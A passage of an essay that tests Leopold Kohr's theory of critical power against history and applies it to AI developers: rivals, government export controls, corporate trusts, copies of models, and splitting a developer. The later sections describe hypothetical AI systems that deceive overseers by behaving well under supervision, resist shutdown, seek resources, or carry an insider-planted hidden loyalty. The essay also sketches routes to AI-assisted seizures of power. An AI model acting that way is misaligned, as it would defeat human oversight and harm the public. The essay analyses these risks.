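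Suppose that *g* and *e* are both 1 and *K* is 0.005. If *p* is 0.96, there are two countries. Half of all meetings are between foreigners, so 48 per cent of meetings end in conflict. If the world becomes safer and *p* falls to 0.84, people prefer four countries. Three quarters of meetings are then between foreigners, so conflict rises to 63 per cent of meetings, and defence spending per head goes up by almost a third. If the borders had stayed where they were, conflict would have fallen to 42 per cent. If *p* fell further, to 0.64, there would be six countries and conflict would fall to 53 per cent. So breaking up countries can cancel out the benefits of a safer world, but it doesn't always.

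Kohr could accept all of this, since he expected small states to fight often. The model counts conflicts rather than deaths, and a hard-fought trade negotiation can count as one. It also assumes that compatriots never fight, so a new border can only add conflict, although real borders sometimes separate people who were already killing each other.

The model is more troubling for Kohr because in it, peace produces small countries. Someone who looks at today's small, peaceful states and concludes that smallness made them peaceful may have cause and effect backwards. A later paper, *War, Peace, and the Size of Countries* (Spolaore and Alesina, 2005), shows that stronger international law could also encourage countries to break up and lead to more local conflicts. Spolaore quotes Machiavelli's view that republics fall apart through "idleness and peace" and unite through "fear and war".

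### Counting the dead per head

A war between two small states usually kills fewer people than a war between two great powers, partly because there are fewer people to kill. But dividing the great powers wouldn't reduce the number of people in the world. Suppose 100 million people live in one country and a war kills 1 per cent of them, or one million. If they lived in ten equal countries and each lost 3 per cent of its people in a war of its own, each country would lose only 300,000 people, but the total would be three million. Kohr's argument therefore holds only if small states lose a smaller share of their people to war over the years, not just fewer people in each war.

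Rahul Oka and colleagues, in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (2017), found that larger societies send more people to war and lose more in total, but lose a smaller proportion of their population. In the Chaco War of 1932–35, Bolivia and Paraguay lost something like 90,000 soldiers out of three or four million people, at least twice the share of its population that Britain lost in the Second World War. Both countries are in South America, which Kohr described as a surviving region of small states and whose wars he compared to spring showers.

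The Thirty Years' War is even harder to reconcile with Kohr's argument. In 1618, the Holy Roman Empire consisted of several hundred principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities, which is close to the map he wanted to bring back. That year, Protestant nobles in Bohemia revolted against their Habsburg ruler. They then offered the crown to a German prince, the Elector Palatine. The conflict drew in one territory after another and lasted until 1648, although by Kohr's reasoning the Empire's many borders should have kept it local. Ernst von Mansfeld, a mercenary commander with no state of his own, led armies that plundered whatever land they crossed. When the army of the Emperor and his Catholic allies stormed the city of Magdeburg in 1631, about 20,000 people died.

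Historians estimate that the Empire lost between about 15 per cent and more than a third of its population, mostly to disease and hunger. In the Second World War, the deadliest war in history, the Soviet Union had the most dead of any great power and lost about 14 per cent of its population. So even on the low estimates, the Empire, a land of small states, lost a larger share of its people.

Kohr could fairly blame the great powers. The Habsburgs ruled far more than one small state, and Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France all sent armies into the Empire. He wanted to divide all the large states of Europe, and the war may show only that small states with large neighbours are in danger. But if small states are safe only when every state within reach is small, dividing only some of the great powers could make matters worse, and nobody has ever tried dividing all of them.

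Even where the average losses are the same, Kohr's argument still has some force, because losses spread across places and decades are easier to recover from. If ten small wars happen in different places and decades, most people are at peace at any one time and can take in refugees and help to rebuild. A war between great powers can hit everyone at once. If nobody would recover from the worst disaster, it may be worth accepting more frequent small ones to avoid it.

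### Power inside small states

Kohr thought small states would also be better governed, because a weak dictator must behave well or fall. Francisco Macías Nguema ruled Equatorial Guinea, a country of about 300,000 people, from 1968 to 1979. His government killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps a third of the population fled or died. The country's small size gave its people little protection from him, though it limited how much harm he could do abroad.

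Such cases are extreme, but researchers have also found that power tends to be more concentrated in small states. Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, used data on most sovereign states since the nineteenth century and found that authority is more dispersed in states with more people. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Concentration*, found the same for most of the measures they tried, including federalism, second chambers of parliament and the share of revenue that local governments control. They argue that a larger population is more varied, which makes it harder to govern from one place, and that its members trust each other less, so they insist on limits to what the centre can do.

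Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) describes an archaeological study of 40 past societies in which population was only weakly connected with how concentrated power was. Larger societies could become more centralised than small ones, but many did not.

For *Politics and democracy in microstates*, Veenendaal (2013) went to San Marino, St Kitts and Nevis, Seychelles and Palau to see how power works in very small countries. The four have little in common except that each holds elections and has fewer than 100,000 people. Citizens knew their politicians personally, but they mostly used this access to ask for favours. Governments filled the civil service with supporters. The press lacked the money to be independent, and parties existed mainly to serve particular leaders. The government dominated the other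 institutions in every country except possibly San Marino, although he found marked interference with the courts only in Seychelles. Corbett, Veenendaal and Connell likewise found dominant leaders and systems of patronage in *The Core Executive and Small States*, which drew on 112 interviews with political elites.

Yet small states are more likely to be democracies. Veenendaal and Corbett (2015), in *Why Small States Offer Important Answers to Large Questions*, point out that a famous study of the countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1990 left out those with fewer than a million people. Including them raises the number from 36 to 56, and 19 of the 20 additions were still democracies when Veenendaal and Corbett wrote. Some of the exceptions to this pattern are in Europe, such as Liechtenstein, which Kohr held up as a peaceful little state. Its prince has much wider powers than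 the monarchs of larger European countries.

Veenendaal doubts that smallness itself produces these democracies, and thinks colonial history, location and relations with larger countries explain more. In Seychelles, President René ran a one-party state until 1991, when the ambassadors of Britain, France and the United States gave him a deadline to restore multiparty politics or face public denunciation. Exiles and critics at home were also pressing him, and the economy was in trouble. Kohr was right that the dictator of a small country is easy to pressure, but much of the pressure on René came from great powers.

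So a large population seems to make a state stronger against outsiders but harder for any one person to control. In *How Scale Matters* (2020), the last chapter of their book, Gerring and Veenendaal treat this as a trade-off between individual and collective power. Kohr mostly wrote about collective power. As Madison hoped, a great power may be less dangerous than we would expect from its size if its leaders need others' agreement before they can act.

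### Can the theory be refuted?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out, so that people can find out if it is wrong. Kohr's theory appears to rule out a great deal, because he wrote that no ideology could drive a nation to attack while its power was below the critical level. But in 1864 Paraguay, which probably had fewer than half a million people, invaded Brazil, which had at least nine million, and the next year it invaded Argentina. Kohr could reply that Paraguay's dictator misjudged his strength, but if he can infer what leaders believed from whether they attacked, no war or peace can count against his theory. His claim that the theory would have made North Korea's attack in 1950 predictable "with mathematical certainty" is much less impressive because he made it after the attack.

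Historians can test the theory if they use other evidence, such as minutes and diaries, to establish what leaders believed. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is a good test, because its leaders discussed the odds at length. They knew that American industry was far larger than theirs, and several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war. They attacked anyway, partly because an American oil embargo meant that Japan would get weaker if they waited. They did not think they were safe from punishment, so in this case Kohr was wrong to call critical power the only cause of war.

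The United States since the Cold War is a test of the opposite kind. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no rival came close to American military power, and American leaders often said so. Kohr had predicted that the country would become aggressive once it understood its strength. Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that it had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended, a much higher proportion than in its earlier history. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without the United Nations' approval. This is roughly what Kohr expected, and a theory that democracies are peaceful would have predicted it less well. But in those years the United States did not try to conquer Canada or Mexico, which were presumably the easiest countries for it to defeat. Kohr could reply that it might still do so, since his prediction had no deadline.

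### A weaker claim

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Kohr's law. People who can harm others without being punished are more likely to do so as the opportunities and rewards grow, and good intentions are a poor safeguard, though some people still refrain. Large states can do more total damage than small ones, and their size is one reason others find them hard to stop. How much damage they do depends on whether anyone inside or outside the state can restrain its leaders, and small size doesn't guarantee that anyone can. This is a good reason to worry about any unit, including a company, whose leaders answer to nobody, but a much weaker reason to expect that splitting one in two would reduce the total harm.

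## Are AI developers too powerful to be checked?

Kohr's warning applies only to a unit with critical power. If an AI developer misbehaves today, rival developers can take its customers and staff, and governments can fine it, shut it down or arrest its executives. The developer would have critical power if its leaders believed that rivals and governments together could no longer stop them.

### Rival developers

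Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. Anthropic led when the current version of the index came out on 27 October, and Google led a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic retook the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). On 18 November, OpenAI was second and Google third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The table shows the score of each company's best model. OpenAI's last figure is its previous model's score plus the five points its newest model gained.

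| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

The companies are also good at different things. In October, Anthropic's models came first in four of the nine tests, OpenAI's in two, and models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI in one each. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used different tests and put OpenAI's newest model first.

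Kohr's test is whether one unit outweighs all the others combined. Scores like these can't be used for that test, because two models that score 60 don't make one that scores 120, but revenue can be added. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year at its current pace and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic would therefore outweigh everyone else only if Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers together earned less than $11 billion a year from AI, which is very unlikely. Anthropic has also committed more money to compute, $895 billion against OpenAI's $750 billion, but that lead is too small for it to outweigh the whole field.

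Even strong rivals are a weak check on some kinds of abuse. Customers can leave if a developer raises its prices, but if its managers secretly use a model to spy on a politician, customers won't know they have a reason to leave.

Public rankings also omit the models that may matter most. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. A Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), adds that both companies hold unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to set out a line of proof for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether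 to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies.

A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous also keeps the model's benefits to itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding tool, called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said Astra had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. Since both leading companies have such models, they may still be roughly level. But if they stopped releasing their best work, outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether one had pulled ahead.

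### Governments

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop the company with the best public model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis ranked it nearly five points above any other developer's best model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns with the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked for Amazon's views. Senior officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

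On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

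Anthropic did not have critical power in June. Although it had the world's leading model, it gave way to a letter from the government. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented". This suggests that a government can find a way to act quickly even without precedent.

The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen next time. The order restricted who could use two models, but Anthropic kept the weights and could still work on the next model. If a developer's power comes mainly from what it does with models it never releases, a ban on release would leave most of that power intact.

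*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that competition also made the order hard to sustain, since comparable models remained available elsewhere. This fits poorly with Kohr's expectation that each unit would be easier to punish when it had many equals. A government that depends on its developers to keep up with other countries may hesitate to punish any developer. But the government obtained additional safeguards, so it may have reversed the order in exchange for them rather than backed down.

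Not every government could have done this. Customers in Germany and Brazil lost Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. German or Brazilian officials could have banned the model at home, but they could not have made Anthropic withdraw it worldwide.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used a more ordinary power, the subpoena, which is a legal demand for information. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The companies evidently still have to answer questions under laws that apply to any business. But an investigation is not a punishment, and consumer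 law is mainly about how a company treats its customers. It might not stop a developer that treated its customers well but became powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

Kohr would also have asked who checks the government. By October the administration had a new system for reviewing AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. If officials can decide in private which models the public may use, they have gained some of the power they are meant to check.

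### Copies, speed and coordination

AI developers employ few people, so their power would have to come from the factors Kohr thought could multiply a society's strength, such as how fast people act and how well they organise. AI changes each of these, and it also gives developers something like a population, because every running copy of a model can do work that a person would otherwise do.

Suppose a developer with a few thousand employees runs 100,000 copies of a model that can do office work as well as a capable person. Each copy works five times as fast as a person and runs 168 hours a week instead of 40. Together they do as much work as 2.1 million full-time employees, roughly the size of the US federal government's civilian workforce. Even if poor coordination wastes half of this effort, the developer still has the equivalent of about a million workers. Distance would hardly matter,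 since the copies can work anywhere with a network connection.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are much smaller so far. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday, according to Liberty. If an AI workday were worth as much as a human one, a group of 1,000 researchers would have had the equivalent of another 3,100. That is a great help to a research group, but it is far smaller than the workforce of a state. Copies of a language model also cannot guard a border or occupy a building without robots or people to act for them.

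Critical power is relative, so it matters who else can run comparable models. If three developers and several governments can all run equally good ones, their advantages partly cancel out, much as Kohr expected differences in technology to even out between states. They would still have an advantage over people who have no such models. Cotra fears that a lead of a few months could grow quickly if one developer alone had a model that greatly sped up AI research.

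### Rulers who need nobody

Dictators and plotters have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and keep factories running, so even people without a vote have some power to resist.

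In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced AI and robots could end an elite's dependence on its people. If a country's wealth and military strength no longer came from its people, its elite would have less reason to educate them, share money with them or let them vote. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. The argument reverses part of Kohr's, because a larger population also has more people who can refuse to obey.

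Researchers describe several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The most direct is for a head of government to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders. The replacement could begin as an efficiency measure, with no need for a conspiracy. By the time the leader gave an illegal order, few people would be able to refuse it.

An insider at a developer might instead give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests and daily use but to favour one person's interests when it had the opportunity. If the developer then used that model to help train the next one, the loyalty could pass to later models. An army or ministry that bought them might use them without knowing about the loyalty. The insider has to hide the loyalty from everyone who examines the model, which is much harder if several independent teams can inspect the training.

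A group with exclusive access to the best models could also gain an advantage. It could use thousands of copies to find weaknesses in military computers, plan a campaign of persuasion and work out how officials would respond. The police, courts and parliament would have weaker tools and might not recognise the plan in time. Giving those institutions access to the same models would reduce the danger without splitting up the developer.

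The danger is greater if a developer and a government join forces. In Carvalho's scenario, governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up firms in energy, transport and other industries. The state then draws the AI companies into its own apparatus for security reasons. The resulting body could harm a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a national strike would.

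In Kohr's terms, a merger of developer and government would remove the developer's strongest opponent. The Commerce Department could punish Anthropic in June because the two were separate and wanted different things. If the same people had controlled both, the task of checking Anthropic would have fallen to Congress, the courts, the voters, rival companies and foreign states. Those are still considerable opponents, so the merger would create critical power only if AI also weakened them or made their cooperation unnecessary.

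### How worried experts are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts gave the risk that AI would concentrate power and resources in a few hands an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. When they picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often.

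The experts estimated an 18 per cent chance that concentration of power would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and an 11 per cent chance if they took practical precautions. The estimate for racing between developers fell further, from about 17 per cent to 7. The experts seem to have thought that practical precautions would reduce the risk from concentrated power less than the risk from racing, and one called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

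The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentration seriously, but its percentages are opinions, not measured frequencies, and they don't show how likely a developer is to become impossible to punish. The experts were also judging whether AI would share its benefits unfairly, which could happen even if governments kept every developer in check. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy, but also a loss of $100 billion, which is small compared with what the leading developers are spending. Each expert could also imagine different precautions.

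### Would good intentions be enough?

Most AI developers say they want to benefit humanity, and Kohr thought such intentions would not survive critical power. Some people who worry about a single dominant AI project compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring can give its owner control of the world, and several wise characters refuse it because they expect it would corrupt them even if they meant to use it well.

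Great power may be dangerous because it insulates the people who hold it from social pressure. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others who have about as much power as they do. Someone who lies to friends or cheats customers tends to lose them, and colleagues point out bad ideas. A person who no longer needs anyone's cooperation escapes these pressures, and may also hear less criticism because the people around them want to stay in favour. A powerful organisation also attracts people who want to control it.

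Kohr focuses on whether anyone can punish the holder of power, but on this view punishment is only one of the pressures that keep people decent. A founder surrounded by admirers might therefore begin to behave badly long before gaining critical power. Someone who could not be punished might also keep behaving well while they still cared what friends and colleagues thought. That fits the experiments on power, in which some leaders with complete impunity still treated others fairly.

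Intentions therefore seem to matter more than Kohr allowed, especially early on. A well-meaning leader can accept limits before they become painful, by giving others the power to dismiss the leader or by sharing access to the best models. Someone who wants to cure diseases would also use the same AI very differently in the first year from someone who wants to rule, even if Kohr were right about how both would behave after fifty years. That first year could matter a great deal if AI makes it possible to change a country's laws or armed forces permanently within a few years.

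But good intentions can also provide an excuse for seeking power. A developer convinced that its rivals are reckless has a reason to gain as much power as it can, and may describe each step as a safety measure. It could be right about its rivals and still be dangerous. Even if it never harmed anyone, other people would have lost control over their future without their consent, which is the loss of freedom that concerned Pettit.

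Several projects would help, because each would have to consider the others, though a small number could collude. A single project could also let many companies adapt and sell its model on equal terms. That would spread the profits, but everyone would still depend on whoever grants the licences.

### Boards, trusts and founders

A company can try to keep its leaders answerable through its rules on who appoints and who can remove directors. Anthropic disclosed its rules in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. As Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share that belongs to a company of theirs. Their control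 ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it protects the company from shareholders who might want it to take risks for profit. Trustees with no shares have less reason to put money first, and they can replace most of the board if the founders go wrong. This may well be better than ordinary shareholder control for a company whose mistakes could hurt millions of people who own none of its shares.

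But shareholders can also put pressure on a company's leaders. Anthropic's founders have become less dependent on them, so much of the burden of checking the founders falls on the trustees. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth is good evidence that they don't care only about money, but it does little to answer Kohr's worry about power, because they keep theirs. The trust's authority has no end date, but it can be amended, so it is only as secure as the rules for amending it.

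OpenAI's structure gives more formal power to a nonprofit. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a public mission, received about 26 per cent of the new for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held most of the rest. However, the foundation's and the company's boards consisted mostly of the same people, who are unlikely to judge themselves strictly.

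An earlier test of this kind of power came on 17 November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to step down. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not enforce its decision against the people the company depended on.

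Someone who admires Altman could see this as a success for accountability, since the employees overruled a board that had explained itself badly. Either way, the employees mattered because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI systems came to do most of the research, a threat to resign would be much less effective, and trustees and directors would have to restrain a chief executive without the employees' help. They would also have to find out what the company was doing with its unreleased models, possibly from reports that those models had helped to write.

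Good governance is therefore a partial answer to Kohr. Like Madison's separation of powers, it can make a strong organisation less dangerous without making it smaller, provided that the overseers have their own information and can act against the leaders' wishes. It also depends on the law outside the company, because a trust's right to remove a director relies on a court being willing to enforce it. A developer that could safely ignore the courts could also ignore its trustees.

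### When the AI holds the power

Kohr's examples, such as the windowpanes he broke as a boy, are about human temptation. An AI system that controlled a company's computers or a country's weapons might feel no pride or greed and take no pleasure in breaking things, so his evidence about people is a weak guide to how it would behave.

A separate concern is that an AI system pursuing a goal might find it useful to obtain more resources, keep running or avoid human interference, even if nobody trained it to want those things for their own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this requires no hostility towards people. It also points out that whether this happens depends on the system, its goal and the limits around it, so a capable AI need not seek power. This argument is more conditional than Kohr's, which is supposed to hold for everyone.

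They describe the problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The formula compares what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences with the ability of developers, governments and others to understand and stop those systems. This resembles Kohr's comparison between a unit and its possible opponents. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two quantities, so the formula helps organise the question but cannot be used to predict when AI will escape control. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a growing gap need not mean that control has failed, since existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

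Part of the opportunity premise may still apply to AI systems. A system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while people could shut it down, and to stop once they could not. One researcher quoted by IT之家 expects that models much cleverer than people could deceive them, and that most of today's methods of control would then fail. We could infer little about such a system from its good behaviour under supervision, just as Kohr could infer little from a weak state's good behaviour about what it would do when it became strong.

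An AI system's goals matter far more than Kohr's theory allows. Kohr could treat intentions as unimportant because he thought that people were much alike and that power would change them in the same way. AI systems trained differently can have very different goals. A model also doesn't become callous through use, as Kohr's executioners did, because use alone doesn't change its weights. A system's power would be less of a worry if developers could reliably give it good goals and confirm that it had them, but they cannot yet do so.

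Anyone who tries to seize power by replacing disloyal soldiers and officials with AI systems has to trust those systems completely, because few people will be left to restrain them. A small group that tries to escape outside control could therefore lose control of its own AI.

Copies of a model also lack the variety that Kohr relied on to keep small societies safe. Among a million government employees with different consciences and loyalties, some will leak a document or refuse an order. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so if one would go along with an abuse, the others probably would too.

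## What does splitting a developer divide, if its models can be copied?

Kohr's premise that division makes each part smaller holds for a country's people. If 60 million of them split into twenty equal states, each state would have 3 million. But if a court broke an AI developer into four companies, each could leave with a complete copy of the weights, and all four would then have a model as capable as the original.

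### What each part would take with it

The four parts could also copy the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, and the records of which experiments worked. They would have to divide the chips, the money, the staff and most of the customers. Each engineer could work for only one of the four, though former colleagues at the other three would probably know much of what that engineer knows.

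The chips matter most, because they limit how many copies of the model a company can run. The hypothetical developer's 100,000 copies did as much work as 2.1 million full-time employees. If it were split equally into four companies, each could run 25,000 copies, which would do the work of 525,000 employees. That would be a serious obstacle for someone who wanted to replace a country's officials with AI, but it wouldn't hinder a plan that needed only a few hundred copies, and four companies could now carry out such a plan instead of one.

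So the division premise is partly true of AI. Four companies with identical model weights would start without the differences in technology that Kohr expected to fade with time, and compute would matter for them as population did in his argument.

A court could try to divide more than the chips by giving the weights to one part and ordering the others to delete their copies. But the part with the weights would be the old developer with fewer chips, and the other three companies could do little to restrain it without a model. It would also be very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

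### How long a part would take to recover

With a quarter of the compute, a part could not at first train a new model on the old scale. If its compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, the number of years it needs to get back there is

t = ln 4 / ln g.

In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If one part of a split developer increased its compute at that rate, its compute would quadruple in about 18 months.

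Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a part could match the old scale in about nine months without buying more chips. With both advantages, its effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and it would need only about six months.

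These figures are rough because You's estimate covers all the new AI chips in the world, and one company could grow much faster or slower. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You found that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. A part that kept up either company's pace would quadruple its spending in 12 to 15 months, but investors might be less willing to lend billions to a company a quarter of the size.

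The sixfold estimate is even less certain. Ho and colleagues used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place them on one scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra compute adds. The results differed so much between families that the yearly saving could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold, which would lengthen the combined recovery from six months to about eight.

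The calculation also assumes that each part would keep benefiting from better methods as quickly as before. Developers find those methods by running experiments, which take up most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Each part could run only about a quarter as many experiments, and the four parts might duplicate some of them.

### Rivals grow too

Kohr cared about how strong a unit is compared with others, and a part that grows to the old developer's size does not thereby regain the old developer's position. Suppose an undivided rival was the same size as the old developer, and its compute and methods improve at the same pace as the part's. The table sets the old developer's training scale at 1, includes growth from both compute and methods, and leaves out the months that training takes.

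| Months after the split | Scale at which the rival can train | Scale at which the part can train | How far the part's best model trails the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Not at all |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 months |
| 12 | 15 | 4 | 6 months |
| 24 | 225 | 56 | 6 months |

The part starts level with its rival because it has a copy of the old model. It then falls behind because it cannot train anything better than that copy for six months. After that, it advances as fast as the rival with a quarter of the compute, but stays about six months behind.

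The result is similar on Ho and colleagues' scale of ability. By their central estimate, a model trained with a quarter of the compute scores about 0.23 points lower. The best models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so that gap is roughly five months of progress.

Chinese developers offer a rough real-world comparison. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively suggests that the gap in ability has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has. This is consistent with the table, although China also has developers much larger than those two.

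If courts could split every frontier developer into four at once, no part would have a larger rival. On these figures, the frontier would stop advancing for about six months and then resume its old pace. Splitting developers would do more to reduce each company's share of the world's AI than to hold back what AI can do, because the reduction in share would last as long as the parts grew no faster than everyone else.

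### How ability spreads without a split

A developer can give its model away by publishing the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can undo this, because people will already have copies on private systems.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, so open-weight models probably trail the leading companies' private models by more.

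Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for the ability to attack and defend computer systems. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months was down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared somewhat older models on 17 tests. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is probably more realistic.

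These estimates can go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important tests. But those tests did not necessarily measure cyber ability, so he may have been right.

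#### Distillation

Competitors can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation takes little data by the standards of AI training. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

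But a small model can learn only part of what a larger one can do. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A smaller model trained on its answers scored 62.1 per cent, and the smallest scored 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A quarter-sized part of a split developer would have only a fourfold disadvantage against an undivided rival, so distillation might nearly close the gap, provided the rival kept selling access to its best models.

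American developers have complained repeatedly about distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of taking 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, and later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

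In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He said that the whole industry uses distillation, which is true but doesn't settle whether these companies broke Anthropic's rules to do it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to present its competitors as copyists. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not show how much Chinese AI owes to distillation, so nobody can say how much longer the lag would be without it.

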